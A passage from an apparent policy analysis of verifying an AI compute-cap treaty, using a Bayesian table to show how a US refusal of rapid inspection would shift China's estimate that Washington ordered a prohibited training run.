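In the worst case, the American government ordered the run. Offers of help would then be useless, and a patient exchange of letters would give the project more time. Like the Soviet Union over Krasnoyarsk, the government could offer an innocent explanation, such as having misread the definition. If China believed it, China might not discover the truth until the model had given the United States a decisive lead. China should therefore demand an inspection within a day and suspend benefits if Washington refuses. If that failed, China could do a matching run and, as a last step, end the cap for both sides.

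China would not know at the start which of these had happened. Its first step should therefore be one that an innocent government can easily accept. It could ask the United States to stop using the model and admit inspectors within 24 hours. Suppose that a government that had not ordered the run would refuse 10 per cent of the time, and one that had ordered it 80 per cent of the time. With invented starting odds, Washington's answer would change China's estimate like this:

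| Cause | Before the request | If Washington accepts | If Washington refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed definition | 60% | 68% | 29% |
| Company hid the run | 25% | 28% | 12% |
| Government ordered it | 15% | 4% | 59% |

In the earlier snapback example, a state should suspend benefits first if it thinks the chance of a real breach is above 20 per cent. If only a breach by the government itself justifies suspension, China should wait while the chance is 15 per cent and suspend benefits once a refusal has raised it to 59 per cent.

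An innocent government might also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets. If innocent governments refused 40 per cent of the time, the chance that Washington had ordered the run would rise to only 26 per cent after a refusal. Inspection methods that revealed less would be easier to accept, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt. Accepting an inspection would not prove innocence, because a government could freeze one copy of the model and keep using another.

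Negotiators could make a state's refusal trigger the first, reversible penalties, such as a suspension of rented computing. The accused state could not then block the process by withholding consent, as it could under the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the penalties could begin without the two governments agreeing on the cause.
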